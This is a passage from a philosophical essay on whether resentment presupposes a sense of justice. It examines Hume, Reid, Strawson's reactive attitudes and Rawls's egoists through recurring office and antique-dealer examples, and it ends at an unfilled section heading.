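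In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac calls the paragraph controversial. Nussbaum's objection, which Vaccari reports, helps to explain why. If justice protects only those who can retaliate, it excludes many people with disabilities and leaves them dependent on others' compassion. Vaccari notes that Baier is more hopeful, because she thinks Hume can explain how the weak join forces and make their masters listen. This may be true of women and colonised peoples, but joining forces does not help infants or animals, and by definition it cannot help creatures incapable of any resistance.

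Vaccari gives resentment a different role. He accepts that people set up the rules of property out of self-interest, and asks how they came to regard breaking them as morally wrong. On the usual interpretation of Hume, they sympathise with the public interest, which injustice damages. Vaccari thinks disapproval based on this sympathy alone would be too feeble to deter anyone. In his view, resentment explains how people first came to blame injustice and later reinforces that blame, although moral blame is not the same as resentment felt on a victim's behalf. He had already argued in *Social Resentment and Justice* (Vaccari 2016) that resentment is crucial to Hume's explanation of the origin of justice and society.

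This is plausible as psychology. A man whose coat has just been stolen is not thinking about the public interest. Once custom has made the coat his, anyone who takes it shows contempt for him, so an old instinct to resent contempt extends to theft. Similarly, an office custom makes the forecast Marta's, and the same instinct makes her furious when Colin ignores the custom.

Hume's text offers less support for it. Vaccari concedes that the part of the *Treatise* about justice never explicitly mentions resentment. A note in the *Enquiry* even counts against it. Hume says there that some Jesuit writers on ethics taught that a man could escape a contract by secretly intending something other than what he said. He asks why mankind was so indignant at them, and answers that everyone saw that society could not survive if such practices were allowed. The indignation here comes from seeing a danger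 to society, the kind of explanation Smith rejected for our approval of punishment. In the first appendix, Hume does say that moral judgement requires a feeling for the happiness of mankind and "a resentment of their misery". But in the eighteenth century "resentment" could simply mean feeling something keenly, and its object here is misery rather than a person one could be angry with.

### A flaw in the theory or a fact about power?

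The passage is hard to fault as a description of how powerful people behave. Suppose Marta puts her own name on the trainees' work. They resent it, but they need her references, and nobody in the firm has thought of making a rule to protect them. If this is all Hume meant, he was right about how conventions tend to develop.

But Hume also says that the strong do the weak no injustice where the weak can do nothing. If the trainees were completely powerless, Marta could say that the custom about credit did not extend to them and that she owed them only kindness. Most people would think her conduct worse because the trainees were helpless.

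Hume leaves the weak creatures with only kindness to protect them, which is awkward given his own argument about the loan. There he denied that kindness could be the original motive for honesty, because property is supposed to be safe from everyone in every possible case, while kindness is weaker in some people than in others and must sometimes fail completely in most people.

His account of moral judgement creates a further problem. Vaccari explains that, for Hume, moral approval arises only when we consider a person's character without reference to our own interests. Anyone who considered the man and the hut this way would sympathise with the creature as well as the man, and would see that a rule protecting the hut was useful. The rule is useless only from the man's point of view, which Hume does not accept as a basis for moral judgement.

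Hume could reply that sympathy might lead us to approve of such a rule but would never have been strong enough to establish it. That is a reasonable point about how justice begins, but it does not follow that the rules must always apply only to those strong enough to bargain over them. Hume says that the habit of blaming injustice can continue without the reflections that first produced it, and that people extend the boundaries of justice as their views broaden. People who had learned to respect one another's property could come to respect the creatures' huts too, just as they gave rights to children who had no part in making the laws. Hume seems to go wrong by inferring whom the rules can protect from who first needed them, and he could drop this inference and still hold that justice is artificial.

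The creatures' own resentment is harder for Hume to dismiss. They are presumably about equally strong, so by his theory they have every reason to set up rules of property among themselves. The creature that built the hut would then understand theft and think the man had robbed it. Hume would have to say the creature was mistaken, because its people's rules do not bind the man. But if the man took the hut without a thought for its builder, the creature would be right that he had shown it contempt, which Hume considered the main part of an injury.

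## A favour and an injury: Reid's argument against Hume

Thomas Reid, who taught moral philosophy at Glasgow, thought Hume was wrong to call justice artificial while calling resentment natural. He argued that nobody can resent an injury without some idea of what an injury is, or have that idea without an idea of justice. So if resentment is natural, the idea of justice must be natural too, and people cannot have invented it.

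Reid, in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), argues roughly as follows:

1. Gratitude and resentment are natural to human beings, as Hume allows.
2. People who can reason feel gratitude for favours and resentment at injuries.
3. A favour is more than is due to us, and an injury is less.
4. Nobody can conceive of what is not due without also conceiving of what is due.
5. To conceive of what is due is to have the notion of justice, so this notion is as natural as gratitude and resentment.

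Reid compares favours, injuries and just acts to lines that are longer than, shorter than or equal to another line. Anyone who understands "longer" and "shorter" also understands "equal". A just act corresponds to the equal line because it is neither a favour nor an injury.

Reid supports the second and third steps with examples. A physician gave a patient with dropsy a medicine containing spiders, meaning to poison him, and it cured him. Once the patient knew the truth, he owed the physician resentment and no gratitude, so a favour requires good will. A favour must also be more than the giver owes. A debtor who pays me may save my credit, and may even intend to, but he has done me no favour. If someone's arm jerks in a convulsion and hits me, he has not injured me. A man who tramples my corn to save his life and offers to pay for it has not injured me either. An executioner who beheads a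 condemned criminal intends the harm, but he does not injure the criminal because he does nothing unjust.

Reid says that the executioner is not an object of resentment. If he means only that resenting the executioner would be unreasonable, Hume can agree, since Hume observed only that most criminals do resent their judges. To show what resentful people think, Reid needs the stronger claim that reasonable people do not resent the executioner, because they see that he has done nothing unjust.

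Reid limits the argument to the "rational exercise" of these feelings. Before children can reason, he says, they love whoever pleases them and resent whoever hurts them, as the cleverer animals do, and this requires no notion of justice. He accepts that the notion comes late, after people have lived in society for some time. He calls it natural in the sense that it grows in us as our bodies grow, without instruction from parents, priests, philosophers or politicians. This makes it innate in the sense that it develops reliably without teaching.

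### A dropped object

Hume called justice artificial because he could find no natural motive for acts such as repaying a loan. Powell and Yaffe give a simpler example in *Reid on Favors, Injuries, and the Natural Virtue of Justice*. X drops something he has no use for. Y finds it, knows that X had it first, and could benefit from it. Z takes it from Y and returns it to X.

When Z returns the thing to X, X has no use for it, Y is worse off, and Z gets nothing. Many just acts are also kind or prudent, so it is hard to tell whether justice moved the person who did them. But here kindness is a reason to leave the thing with Y, and Z has no self-interested reason to interfere. The only reason to return it is that doing so is just. If people without any conventions would be moved to return it for that reason, there is a natural motive to be just.

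Powell and Yaffe think this makes Reid's task easier. In Hume's theory, an onlooker approves of an act by sharing the feelings of the person who does it or of those it affects. X and Y get no pleasure from Z's act, but Z presumably approves of it, and an onlooker can share his approval. So if people without conventions could see that the thing was owed to X, they would approve of returning it, and their approval would give them a motive to do so. Justice would then be a natural virtue by Hume's own standards. Powell and Yaffe conclude that Hume must deny that gratitude and resentment give people a notion of what is owed.

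Hume may have slightly more room to reply than they allow. He argued that the merit of an act cannot be the original motive for doing it, so he could ask what Z found to approve of in returning the thing. Reid would answer that Z simply sees that the thing belongs to X. Hume and Reid would then disagree about whether people can see this without a convention.

### Conceiving both sides

The fourth step relies on a principle that Powell and Yaffe call "conceive both sides", which holds that nobody can conceive one of two contradictories without conceiving the other. It is enough for Reid's argument that someone who thinks an act unjust has some idea of just acts, even if she cannot imagine that same act as just. It looks hard to deny that she has such an idea, because "undeserved" seems to mean simply "not deserved".

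Reid thought Hume accepted the principle, and quoted his remark that when we disagree with someone, "we conceive both sides of the question". Powell and Yaffe reply that Hume was discussing belief and meant the remark to apply only to some beliefs. Hume had just said that nobody can conceive anything contrary to a demonstration. So in his view we can conceive that two and two make four, but not that they don't. At most, he accepts the principle for matters of fact, such as whether bread nourishes.

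Whether the principle also covers moral ideas depends on what Hume thought a moral judgement was, which scholars dispute. If judging an act wrong means believing that impartial observers would disapprove of it, then the judgement is a belief about a matter of fact, so the principle would apply and Reid's fourth step would stand.

Hume could reply, however, that the judgement is only a feeling. Marta and a friend of Colin's both know that he presented her forecast as his own, but only Marta judges that he injured her. On this view, they may conceive of the act in the same way and differ only in how they feel about it. A person can have one feeling without being capable of its opposite. Powell and Yaffe imagine people who can feel approval but never disapproval. Similarly, people might naturally disapprove of injuries but have no feeling about just acts. Reid makes this reply easier by admitting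 that no animal feeling prompts us to be just in the way that affection prompts us to be kind.

Powell and Yaffe do not think this refutes Reid, because a feeling without content may not be a conception of anything. Also, if Marta's resentment is such a feeling, it cannot include the thought that Colin wronged her. Anyone who thinks resentment does include this thought has good reason to side with Reid here.

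### The birdhouse

Hume can also deny that gratitude and resentment require any notion of the undeserved. In another of Powell and Yaffe's examples, X finds a piece of wood that nobody has ever possessed, makes a birdhouse from it and hangs it in a tree. The wind blows it away, and Y brings it back. A small child in X's place would be grateful to get it back. Reid thinks an adult would not be, though he might be grateful for the trouble Y took.

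Reid cannot explain the difference by saying that the adult knows the birdhouse is his, because Hume denies that anyone owns anything before there are conventions. Reid can say only that adults respond differently to things they have possessed and worked on. Hume could accept this and still deny that they have any idea of desert. As Powell and Yaffe point out, a plant grows towards the sun without any conception of where the sun is. Bees take more interest in flowers of an unfamiliar colour, but this does not show that they have a concept of novelty. Goosebumps depend on the temperature, but people get them without thinking about it.

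Hume thinks an injury consists mainly in the contempt it shows, which suggests how resentment could work this way. On Vaccari's reading, once people regard breaking a rule as a sign of contempt, they will resent anyone who breaks it, even someone who did not know the rule. They can feel this resentment without thinking about what they deserve. Reid could ask why contempt would make people angry unless they thought they deserved better. Hume could answer that contempt hurts people whether or not they deserve it.

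The comparison with goosebumps is a little unfair to Reid. Telling someone that the room is warm will not get rid of his goosebumps, but the physician's patient would go from gratitude to resentment if he learned one fact about the physician's intentions. His feelings evidently depend on what he thinks. Reid's examples of repaid debts, trampled corn and executions also have little in common except that they all involve what is due, so it is hard to say what else reasonable people are responding to. But Hume could reply that debts and executioners exist only where there are contracts and courts. People who know about these have already learned about justice from society, so their reactions do not show what people would feel without it.

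Reid has a further reason to think that grateful people must have the idea of desert. As Powell and Yaffe explain, he thinks we can credit people with a grateful act only if they have resolved to live by a rule of gratitude. The rule is to repay benefits they were not owed, and they cannot adopt it without understanding what it is to be owed something. Someone who responded only to facts about possession and work would behave as grateful people do without being grateful.

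Hume rejects most of this theory. He thinks we can hold people responsible for acts that come from their motives and character, whether or not they have resolved to follow a rule. Powell and Yaffe therefore conclude that Reid fails to refute Hume on Hume's own premises, though his argument works for anyone who accepts his view of the mind. This seems right, and it leaves open whether Hume or Reid had the better view of the mind.

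### If only animal resentment is natural

Hume could also accept that resentment is natural but say he meant only the kind that animals have. In *The Principles of Action*, another essay in the same book, Reid himself adopts Butler's distinction between sudden and deliberate resentment. Even a mouse has the sudden kind, and will bite when it cannot run away. Only deliberate resentment requires believing that someone has done or intended an injury.

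Reid takes from Locke the case of a man cured of madness by a harsh and painful operation. The patient was deeply grateful to the man who operated on him but could never bear to see him again. Reid thinks reason made the patient grateful and animal resentment caused the aversion.

Even sudden resentment involves some thought, in Reid's view. He thinks nobody can resent a knife while regarding it as lifeless, so a man angry with one must briefly imagine that it can feel punishment. Reid suggests that small children think everything around them is alive, and that adults sometimes slip back into this belief. But believing that something can suffer is very different from believing that it has done an injustice.

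We can also feel both kinds of resentment on behalf of others. Reid says that pity for a sufferer makes us resent whoever caused the suffering as naturally as concern for ourselves makes us resent wrongs done to us. So Joan's pity for Marta might be enough to make her angry at Colin, but her anger would be deliberate resentment only if she believed he had wronged Marta.

Hume seems to be describing the sudden kind of resentment when he compares resentment with hunger and says that harm can anger us before we have any thought of injury. If this is all he meant, Reid's argument moves from a feeling that Hume considers natural to a different one that he may not consider natural. Hume could say that we are born with a tendency to get angry when someone hurts us, and that we come to resent injuries as such only after society teaches us what counts as an injury.

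Reid can still say that anyone who resents an injury as an injury has some idea of justice. But he can no longer rely on Hume's concession to show that this idea is natural. He must show separately that deliberate resentment develops without teaching, and he offers little evidence for this. He says that feelings about injury are equally strong in the most primitive and the most civilised tribes, but children in every tribe have had years of instruction by the time they can reason. Hume's examples do not settle the matter either, since a change that follows years of teaching might still result from growing up.

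### Injuries to the body and to property

Reid also complains that Hume's argument covers only part of justice, namely property and contracts. According to Reid, one person can also injure another in his person, family, liberty or reputation. He thinks everyone has a natural right to be safe in these, so that even if there were only two men on earth, one could wrong the other. Powell and Yaffe similarly note that Hume does not claim that locking a man up against his will harms him only where there are conventions.

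Reid's argument is most convincing about these natural rights. A man knocked down for no reason can feel wronged without knowing any customs about ownership. Hume could accept this without giving up his account of property. Part of the disagreement would then be verbal, because Hume would call the blow inhumane and Reid would call it unjust.

Hume and Reid would still disagree about creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment. Hume imagines such creatures and thinks justice would not protect them. In *Morals*, the essay that contains his argument about favours and injuries, Reid accuses Hume of deriving right from power, as Thomas Hobbes had done. He adds that justice would be very useful to the creatures, so Hume must be counting only its usefulness to us.

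Property is harder for Reid because his argument defines an injury by what is due. Hume rejects the common definition of justice as giving everyone his due, since it assumes that people have rights and property before justice exists. Reid agrees that nobody is born with property, but he compares the earth to a public theatre, where anyone may take an empty seat and nobody may then turn him out. He also derives property from natural rights. The right to life includes a right to the food one has gathered, and the right to liberty includes a right to what one produces by innocent work. Taking what a man has made is therefore the same kind of injustice as putting him in chains.

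This plausibly explains why it would be wrong to take X's birdhouse. It is less helpful with Marta's forecast, since a minister who takes the credit for her officials' speeches does them no injury. It is least helpful with the object that X dropped. X does not need it to live, he may not have made it, and he would be just as free without it. Reid even thinks that an innocent person's right to necessities outweighs a rich man's right to his riches, so if Y needed the object to survive, justice might allow him to keep it. Otherwise, the reason for returning it seems to be that X had it first. The theatre comparison also relies on this rule of first possession, which Hume could say is a convention.

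## A trodden hand: Strawson on the reactive attitudes

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, used the example of a trodden hand to remind philosophers how much people care about what others feel and intend towards them. If someone treads on a man's hand, the pain may be just as sharp whether the other person slipped while trying to help him, did not care that he was there, or wanted to hurt him. But the man will resent the contempt or the malice in a way that he will not resent the slip. Gratitude depends on good will in the same way, as Reid had argued.

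Smith and Hume had already noticed that contempt can anger people more than damage does. Strawson adds that resentment expresses a demand. People demand some good will or regard from everyone they deal with, though its form depends on the relationship. Marta demands little more of a stranger in the street than that he look where he is going. She demands that Colin not pass off her work as his, and that a close friend visit her in hospital. Sometimes the only injury is the failure to meet this demand, as when Colin pointedly ignores her in the corridor. If he asks her to forgive him, he admits that she could properly resent the attitude he showed, and he disowns it. She forgives him by accepting this and giving up her resentment.

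Reid argued that nobody can resent an injury without an idea of what is due to him. Whether Strawson has to agree depends on what resentment's demand for goodwill involves.

### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson examines resentment by asking what makes people drop it. Some pleas excuse the act. His examples include "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". Anyone who accepts such a plea still demands good will from the man who trod on the hand, but concludes that he did not lack it. The victim can still resent him if he does it again out of spite.

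Other pleas exempt the agent. Strawson's examples, in the language of his time, include "He's only a child", "He's a hopeless schizophrenic" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part". Anyone who accepts one of these stops making the usual demand, at least for the behaviour in question. Strawson also briefly mentions pleas about a normal person in abnormal circumstances, such as "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently". He remarks that we resent the man less because we normally deal with him under normal stresses.

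If Colin did credit Marta on the deleted slide, that excuses him. If he has a delusion that he made the forecast himself, he is exempt. If his daughter was dangerously ill that week, Marta may decide that he was not himself.

Strawson also exempts anyone who wholly lacks a moral sense, meaning someone who never feels guilt, remorse or obligation. McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, explains why such exemptions make sense. If the reactive attitudes express a demand, it is appropriate to direct them only at people who can understand the demand and live up to it. So something like a sense of justice matters in the person who is resented, whether or not the resentful person needs one too. Uncomfortably, this means that if Colin is incapable of feeling that he owes anybody anything, Marta has less reason to resent him than if he had merely ignored his conscience, though many victims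 would resent him more.

### Pity without resentment

When Marta exempts Colin, she moves from what Strawson calls the participant attitude, in which she deals with him as a party to a relationship, to the objective attitude. She now sees him as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. Strawson says that if her attitude is wholly objective, she can fight Colin or negotiate with him, but she cannot quarrel or reason with him.

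People can also take this attitude towards a normal adult. Marta might get tired of being furious and start to study Colin as an example of office ambition. Strawson says people may do this out of curiosity, for reasons of policy, or to get relief from the strains of involvement, but he thinks nobody can keep it up for long with everyone.

The objective attitude can include repulsion, fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or the love that two adults feel for each other. Strawson also excludes anger, but this exclusion seems too strong if "anger" covers what people feel at a stone or a screaming toddler. Hieronymi (2024) makes a better distinction in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, counting frustration, disappointment and relief as objective attitudes because people have them towards things that nobody willed.

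Butler and Smith thought that pity and indignation could restrain each other. Strawson's distinction suggests that pity can also replace indignation. If onlookers come to see an offender as deranged, they stop demanding good will from him and so stop feeling indignant. The offender may not welcome this. Strawson thinks it offends an offender's humanity to treat his punishment purely as a way to control him, and Colin might well prefer Marta's resentment to her pity.

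But Strawson does not say pity is always objective. Joan pities Marta for losing the promotion and does not want to manage or cure her. He also says the participant and objective attitudes are not altogether exclusive, so someone could pity a murderer for his terrible childhood and still be indignant at the murder.

### The moral solipsist

Strawson counts resentment among the personal reactive attitudes, which are responses to how others regard us. Indignation is its "vicarious" counterpart, a response to how people regard others. Strawson calls it a moral attitude because it need not concern oneself, though it sometimes does. Self-reactive attitudes, such as guilt, remorse and the sense of obligation, arise from the demands people make on themselves for the sake of others.

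Strawson thinks these attitudes go together because they rest on the same demand for regard. Marta demands it from others for herself, Joan demands it from Colin for Marta, and Colin, if he feels guilty, demands it from himself. Strawson imagines a man who resents every slight to himself and feels guilty whenever he slights somebody else, but feels nothing when other people slight one another. This man would see himself as the only person with a general claim on human regard and the only person from whom everyone else could claim it. Strawson calls him a moral solipsist and doubts that he is even conceivable. He says that anyone else who had one or two of these kinds of attitude without a trace of the rest would be "a moral idiot or a saint".

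Botting (2016), in *The Resentful and the Indignant*, thinks resentment and indignation are less closely connected than this. A bystander who sees one man tread on another's toe may feel no indignation, although he would have resented it if the toe had been his own. Botting finds this odd but not irrational. People are already committed to their own relationships and do not need to justify the resentment that goes with them. But they are not parties to strangers' relationships, so they can ask whether indignation is called for. He adds that people usually resent first and look for reasons afterwards, but are more likely to deliberate before they become indignant.

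Strawson's view allows for the bystander, since he accepts that people have these attitudes in different degrees and rules out only their complete separation. A man who shrugs when someone steps on a stranger's toe may be furious when someone cheats his sister. But the view also allows for people who feel indignation only on behalf of their family or nation. Strawson says that the demand for regard covers everyone "as we now think", which suggests that it once covered fewer people. His account of human nature therefore does not guarantee that a person's indignation will extend to everyone justice covers.

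### What comes with human society

Strawson distinguishes three questions about the reactive attitudes: what causes them in general, when they are natural or appropriate, and what life without them would be like. He says he is not much concerned with their causes. So when he calls these attitudes natural, he is not offering a theory of how a child or a species comes to have them.

Strawson claims that the general framework of reactive attitudes comes with human society. People can criticise or justify particular attitudes within it, as when a friend tells Marta that someone else deleted the slide, so she should stop resenting Colin. But Strawson says the framework as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". In a footnote he compares it with induction, the practice of forming expectations from past experience. People can improve their standards for judging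 causes, but they never chose to reason in this way and could not give it up.

All this is compatible with babies being born without resentment and having to be taught it. Hieronymi compares the framework to the use of language, which also comes with human society, although every child has to learn a language from other people. Strawson traces the attitudes both to human nature and to "our membership of human communities". He accepts that they take different forms at different times and in different cultures, and doubts only that we could recognise a group with none of them as a human society.

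Strawson's claim is closest to the "found in all societies" sense of "innate", of the four senses, but he did not reach it by surveying societies. As Hieronymi reconstructs his reasoning, no society can exist unless its members mostly keep some rules, for example against murder and theft. In human societies, people establish these rules by being ready to resent those who break them. A group that kept order only by surveillance and punishment, or by fear of the afterlife, would not be recognisably human. Hieronymi cheerfully calls this armchair anthropology, and points out that such an argument gives us confidence that some such framework exists but does not explain its origin.

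Critics reply that the reactive attitudes are not as basic as fear or love. According to McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, some regard them as cultural artefacts, which people acquire under particular historical conditions. Botting notes that some people renounce retributive feelings, often for religious reasons, and thinks whole cultures could do so. Strawson can accept much of this. On Hieronymi's interpretation, he would allow for a society whose members respond to disregard with a special form of disappointment and never with resentment. But then his argument shows only that every society has some response that plays the same role as resentment, not that resentment is universal.

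### Could everyone be exempt?

Strawson made these claims to answer a worry about free will. Determinism is roughly the thesis that earlier causes necessitate everything that happens, including what people do. Some philosophers argue that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame and we should give up resentment altogether.

Strawson replies that determinism would not give everyone an excuse, since it does not imply that nobody ever means any harm. He argues that it would not exempt everyone either. We exempt people because they are incapable of ordinary adult relationships, and he thinks it self-contradictory to suppose that "abnormality is the universal condition". He adds that people could not in practice take the objective attitude towards everyone, whatever theory they believed. If they could choose, the rational way to decide would be to ask whether human life would be richer or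 poorer without these attitudes.

Many readers have taken Strawson's remark about what people can do as his main argument. On that reading, resentment is a fixed fact of psychology, and his view is much closer to a claim that resentment is innate. Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, compares this interpretation to saying that we are incapable of remembering everything we are told. She objects that it does not explain why Strawson twice accuses his opponent of something like a contradiction. In her view, he means "ordinary" in a statistical sense. We exempt people who cannot relate to others as most people do, so nothing that is true of everybody could put everybody outside the ordinary range.

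Russell (2011), in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, thinks Strawson confuses being abnormal with being incapacitated. If everyone went blind, blindness would be normal, but nobody would be able to see. Similarly, determinism might deprive everyone of a capacity that blame requires. Hieronymi has an answer. She thinks that what people demand of one another changes with what is ordinary. In a world of blind people, nobody would demand that others look where they are treading, but people would still resent those who trod on them on purpose.

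This seems right about sight. It works less well for the capacity to understand and meet demands at all, because if everyone lost that capacity, people would have no demands left to adjust. Asking who is normal cannot settle whether determinism would have such an effect.

Strawson later gave up part of the argument. According to De Mesel's *Taking the Straight Path* (2022), the philosopher Rajendra Prasad objected that determinism might make resentment inappropriate directly, without supplying any of the familiar excuses or exemptions. Strawson agreed that his argument either failed to rule this out or assumed what it was supposed to prove. He then listed ordinary conditions of responsibility, such as knowing what one is doing and not acting under overwhelming compulsion, and said he saw no conflict between them and determinism. This made him a rather traditional defender of the view that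 determinism and responsibility are compatible, and he said he was content to be in Hume's company.

### Russell on Strawson and Hume

Strawson resembles Hume on more than determinism. McKenna and Russell point out that both philosophers treat our moral reactions to other people as a given of human nature, and hold that beliefs about conduct and character produce these reactions. Both also think that sceptical arguments are powerless against certain natural commitments. Strawson later found a similar thought in Reid, who compared our natural belief in external objects with our natural tendency to respond morally. Hume and Reid were on opposite sides of the old quarrel about justice, but they agreed that people have some of their responses by nature, before any philosophical argument, so Strawson could draw on both.

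Russell thinks Strawson failed to separate two claims about nature. Human beings may be naturally liable to resentment, and this liability may need no justification. It does not follow that they will go on resenting in particular cases even when they judge that resentment is never justified. Russell finds this second claim implausible, and thinks it would be disturbing if true, since people would be unable to stop doing what they recognised as unjust. Someone naturally prone to fear can still stop being afraid of a particular dog once he learns it is harmless.

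Russell's main objection is that Strawson has no proper account of moral capacity, the set of abilities that makes someone an appropriate target of resentment. Russell finds a similar difficulty in Hume. The appropriate targets can't simply be whichever people others tend to resent, because a whole community might resent the wrong ones. If everyone in a village resented an epileptic for his seizures, they would all be mistaken. Strawson's remark about people who lack a moral sense suggests that the missing capacity includes being able to feel guilt and obligation, but he does not develop this. R. Jay Wallace, whose narrower account centres on resentment, indignation and guilt, has tried to explain what moral capacity consists of.

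McKenna and Russell also ask whether the reactive attitudes are mere feelings or necessarily include beliefs. This uncertainty matters more to the content claim, that to resent is to think oneself wronged. Strawson writes that our feelings "depend upon, or involve," our beliefs about other people's attitudes. If they only depend on beliefs, Marta's belief that Colin despises her could cause her resentment without being part of it, which is what Hume needed to say in reply to Reid. If they involve beliefs, the belief is part of the resentment. But even then it is a belief about Colin's attitude, and believing that he despises her is different from believing that he has wronged her.

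### Is a demand for good will a demand for justice?

Good will and justice are not the same. A friend who forgets Marta's birthday may show too little regard for her without doing her an injustice. The directors might wish all their staff well and still promote people by an unfair rule. Marta could then complain of injustice but have no one to resent, at least until she explained the problem and the directors ignored her.

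The two can also differ in how the strong treat the weak. Hume thought we would owe his weak creatures gentleness but not justice. A man who pitied one of them while taking its hut would be treating it much as Strawson says we treat those we exempt, without recognising any claim. Yet Strawson exempts people only if they are incapable of ordinary relationships, and Hume's creatures can reason and resent. They lack only power. On Strawson's view, there seems to be no ground for exempting the man from their demands or ignoring their resentment, whether or not a convention protects their huts.

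It is harder to say what makes this a demand rather than a wish. A woman whose love is not returned may care intensely about the man's feelings and be badly hurt by his indifference. But if she is fair-minded, she does not resent him, because she does not think he had to love her. Strawson lists hurt feelings alongside resentment, but hurt feelings do not seem to require any demand. De Mesel notes that the philosopher Gary Watson distinguishes a basic concern about other people's good will from a basic demand for it. Reid could say that the thought that good will is due turns the concern into a demand.

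Stephen Darwall's theory would support Strawson. Miller, in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, recounts Darwall's example of a man who is standing on someone's foot. The victim's pain gives everyone a reason to help, and the man differs from the others only in how easily he can do so. The victim's demand that he get off gives him a different kind of reason, which depends on the victim's authority to make the demand. Darwall calls such reasons "second-personal" because one person addresses them to another. Darwall's *Bipolar Obligation* ties moral obligation to accountability, and accountability to the standing to address legitimate claims and demands. On this view, even unspoken resentment implicitly addresses such a claim to someone able to answer it.

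If Darwall is right, resentment involves a great deal of moral thought. In the 3:AM interview *From the Second Person*, he says that moral rights just are what moral agents have the authority to claim from one another. Mill defined injustice as a wrong to someone who had a right to better treatment. Together, these views imply that resenting someone is very close to accusing him of injustice. It is hard to believe that a small child makes such an accusation, and *Reactive Attitudes and Second-Personal Address* even reports that Darwall considers resentment and blame distinctively modern moral attitudes. One could soften the theory by saying that authority determines when resentment is warranted but that the resentful person need not think about authority, though the theory would then support only the claim about fittingness.

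Strawson's account of the demand is simpler. "The making of the demand", he writes, "is the proneness to such attitudes." On this account, for Marta to demand regard from Colin is for her to be ready to resent him if he shows contempt for her. She does not first accept a principle that he owes her regard and then resent him for breaking it. Strawson even thinks that philosophers can recover what people mean by desert, guilt and justice only by attending to these attitudes. His view reverses the claim that people resent because they accept principles of justice.

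Hieronymi considers whether the account is circular, since people resent others for disregarding demands that consist in the readiness to resent. She replies that the account describes only the form of the demands, and that their content must come from elsewhere. For example, a society might demand that people avoid deceit, help when it is easy, or credit a forecast to whoever drew it up.

Reid would still want to know how being prone to resentment differs from being prone to anger. A dog that snarls whenever someone treads on its paw is not demanding good will. Strawson's best answer is that resentment belongs to a larger pattern of responses. Marta's anger fades when she learns that Colin was not to blame, and an apology can end it. She is also indignant when others suffer the same treatment, and feels guilty when she inflicts it. Someone who responds in all these ways treats good will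 as something people owe one another, even if she has never put this into words. She can see certain acts as wrong and be moved by that, so she has at least the beginnings of a sense of justice. But she has this sense because her responses include indignation and guilt, and anger that merely stops when the victim learns the injury was an accident requires far less.

If resentment consists in such a pattern, it can develop gradually. Strawson says that parents have to compromise between the objective and participant attitudes, treating a child partly as someone to train and partly as someone who can answer for what he does. These dealings begin as rehearsals, he says, and slowly turn into the real thing. He says that young children are "not yet truly capable of either" resenting others or being objects of resentment. By his standard, a two-year-old who screams when her brother takes her toy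 does not fully resent him yet, however angry she is.

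## Two egoists who cannot resent: Rawls on the sense of justice

Strawson thought that to demand regard from people is simply to be prone to resent them when they withhold it, so nobody needs to accept a principle first. The American political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), holds that resentment does require accepting a principle first. He imagines two egoists, people who act justly only when it serves their interests. One deceives the other, and the victim finds out. Rawls says that the victim can be enraged but has no ground for complaint and is incapable of resentment.

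Rawls gives no details, so suppose the egoists are antique dealers called Fox and Crane. Fox sells Crane a table as Georgian, knowing that a carpenter made it last year. Crane would happily have done the same to Fox. Crane may shout, plan to get even, and wish that people were friendlier to him. Rawls would call this anger or annoyance. He makes an exception for self-deception, presumably to allow for an egoist who has persuaded himself that he believes in honesty. He also admits that anger and resentment can look the same for a while, though he thinks we can usually tell them apart eventually.

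### The explanation a person would give

Rawls distinguishes moral feelings by how the person would explain them, not by the sensations that accompany them. An angry man may tremble and feel his stomach tighten, but someone can be indignant without any of this. If a man says that he feels bad because he expects to be punished, he is describing fear. If he says that his past choices have turned out badly for him, he is describing regret. He feels guilty only if he would explain his feeling by citing a wrong, such as taking more than his fair share. Resentment and indignation also require an explanation that cites a wrong.

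The explanation need not be true, but the person must accept it. So Marta resents Colin even if he did credit her on a slide that somebody deleted. Rawls's example is a man whose strict religious sect taught him that going to the theatre is wrong. He no longer believes this, but he still feels uneasy at a play and calls the feeling guilt. Rawls says it is not proper guilt, because the man does not intend to apologise to anyone or give up the theatre.

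So far this is the content claim, that to resent is to think oneself wronged. Rawls goes further and says that resentment presupposes accepting the principles of right and justice. Crane can say "Fox cheated me", so Rawls has to show that Crane cannot mean it as a complaint.

Whether Crane can mean it depends on what sort of egoist he is. Some egoists think everyone may pursue his own interests as he pleases. If Crane believes this, Fox broke no rule Crane recognises. But a free-riding egoist thinks everyone else should be honest while he makes exceptions for himself. If Crane is one, he can explain his anger by citing a rule he sincerely believes Fox was bound to keep.

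Rawls excludes this kind of egoist by requiring a conception of justice that would be reasonable in his original position, an imagined situation in which people choose principles for their society as equals. This requirement seems too strong. A duke who is furious because a farm worker did not take off his hat relies on a principle that nobody would choose as an equal, but he still thinks the man has wronged him. Rawls allows that people can resent because of mistaken beliefs about what happened, and it is hard to see why mistaken beliefs about justice should be different.

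The phrase "ground for complaint" also conflates whether resentment is fitting with whether the person can feel it. Most people think it is wrong to swindle a swindler, and an honest customer who overheard the sale could understandably be indignant on Crane's behalf. If so, resentment would be fitting for Crane, even if he is unable to feel it.

### Why the egoists have no friends

According to Rawls, people who act justly only out of self-interest also lack friendship, affection and trust. If one person cares about another, he is afraid for her when she is in danger and grieves when she dies. He is also indignant when someone treats her unjustly, and feels guilty if he does so himself. Rawls thinks these tendencies belong together, and writes that love "sometimes expresses itself in sorrow, at other times in indignation."

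Smith and Reid thought that feeling for a victim makes us angry at whoever hurt her. Rawls's account suggests a different relation between pity and indignation. If Joan is fond of Marta, her pity and her indignation both express that fondness, and neither has to cause the other. But only the indignation requires her to accept a principle that Colin broke. Rawls adds that such principles are normally enough for indignation by themselves, so Joan could also be indignant on behalf of a stranger, though less strongly than for a friend.

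Rawls concludes that we could not get rid of resentment and indignation without also losing love and trust. He thinks this helps those of us who have a sense of justice to accept it, despite the unpleasant feelings that come with it. He does not offer it as a reason for Fox and Crane to behave justly.

### From parents to principles

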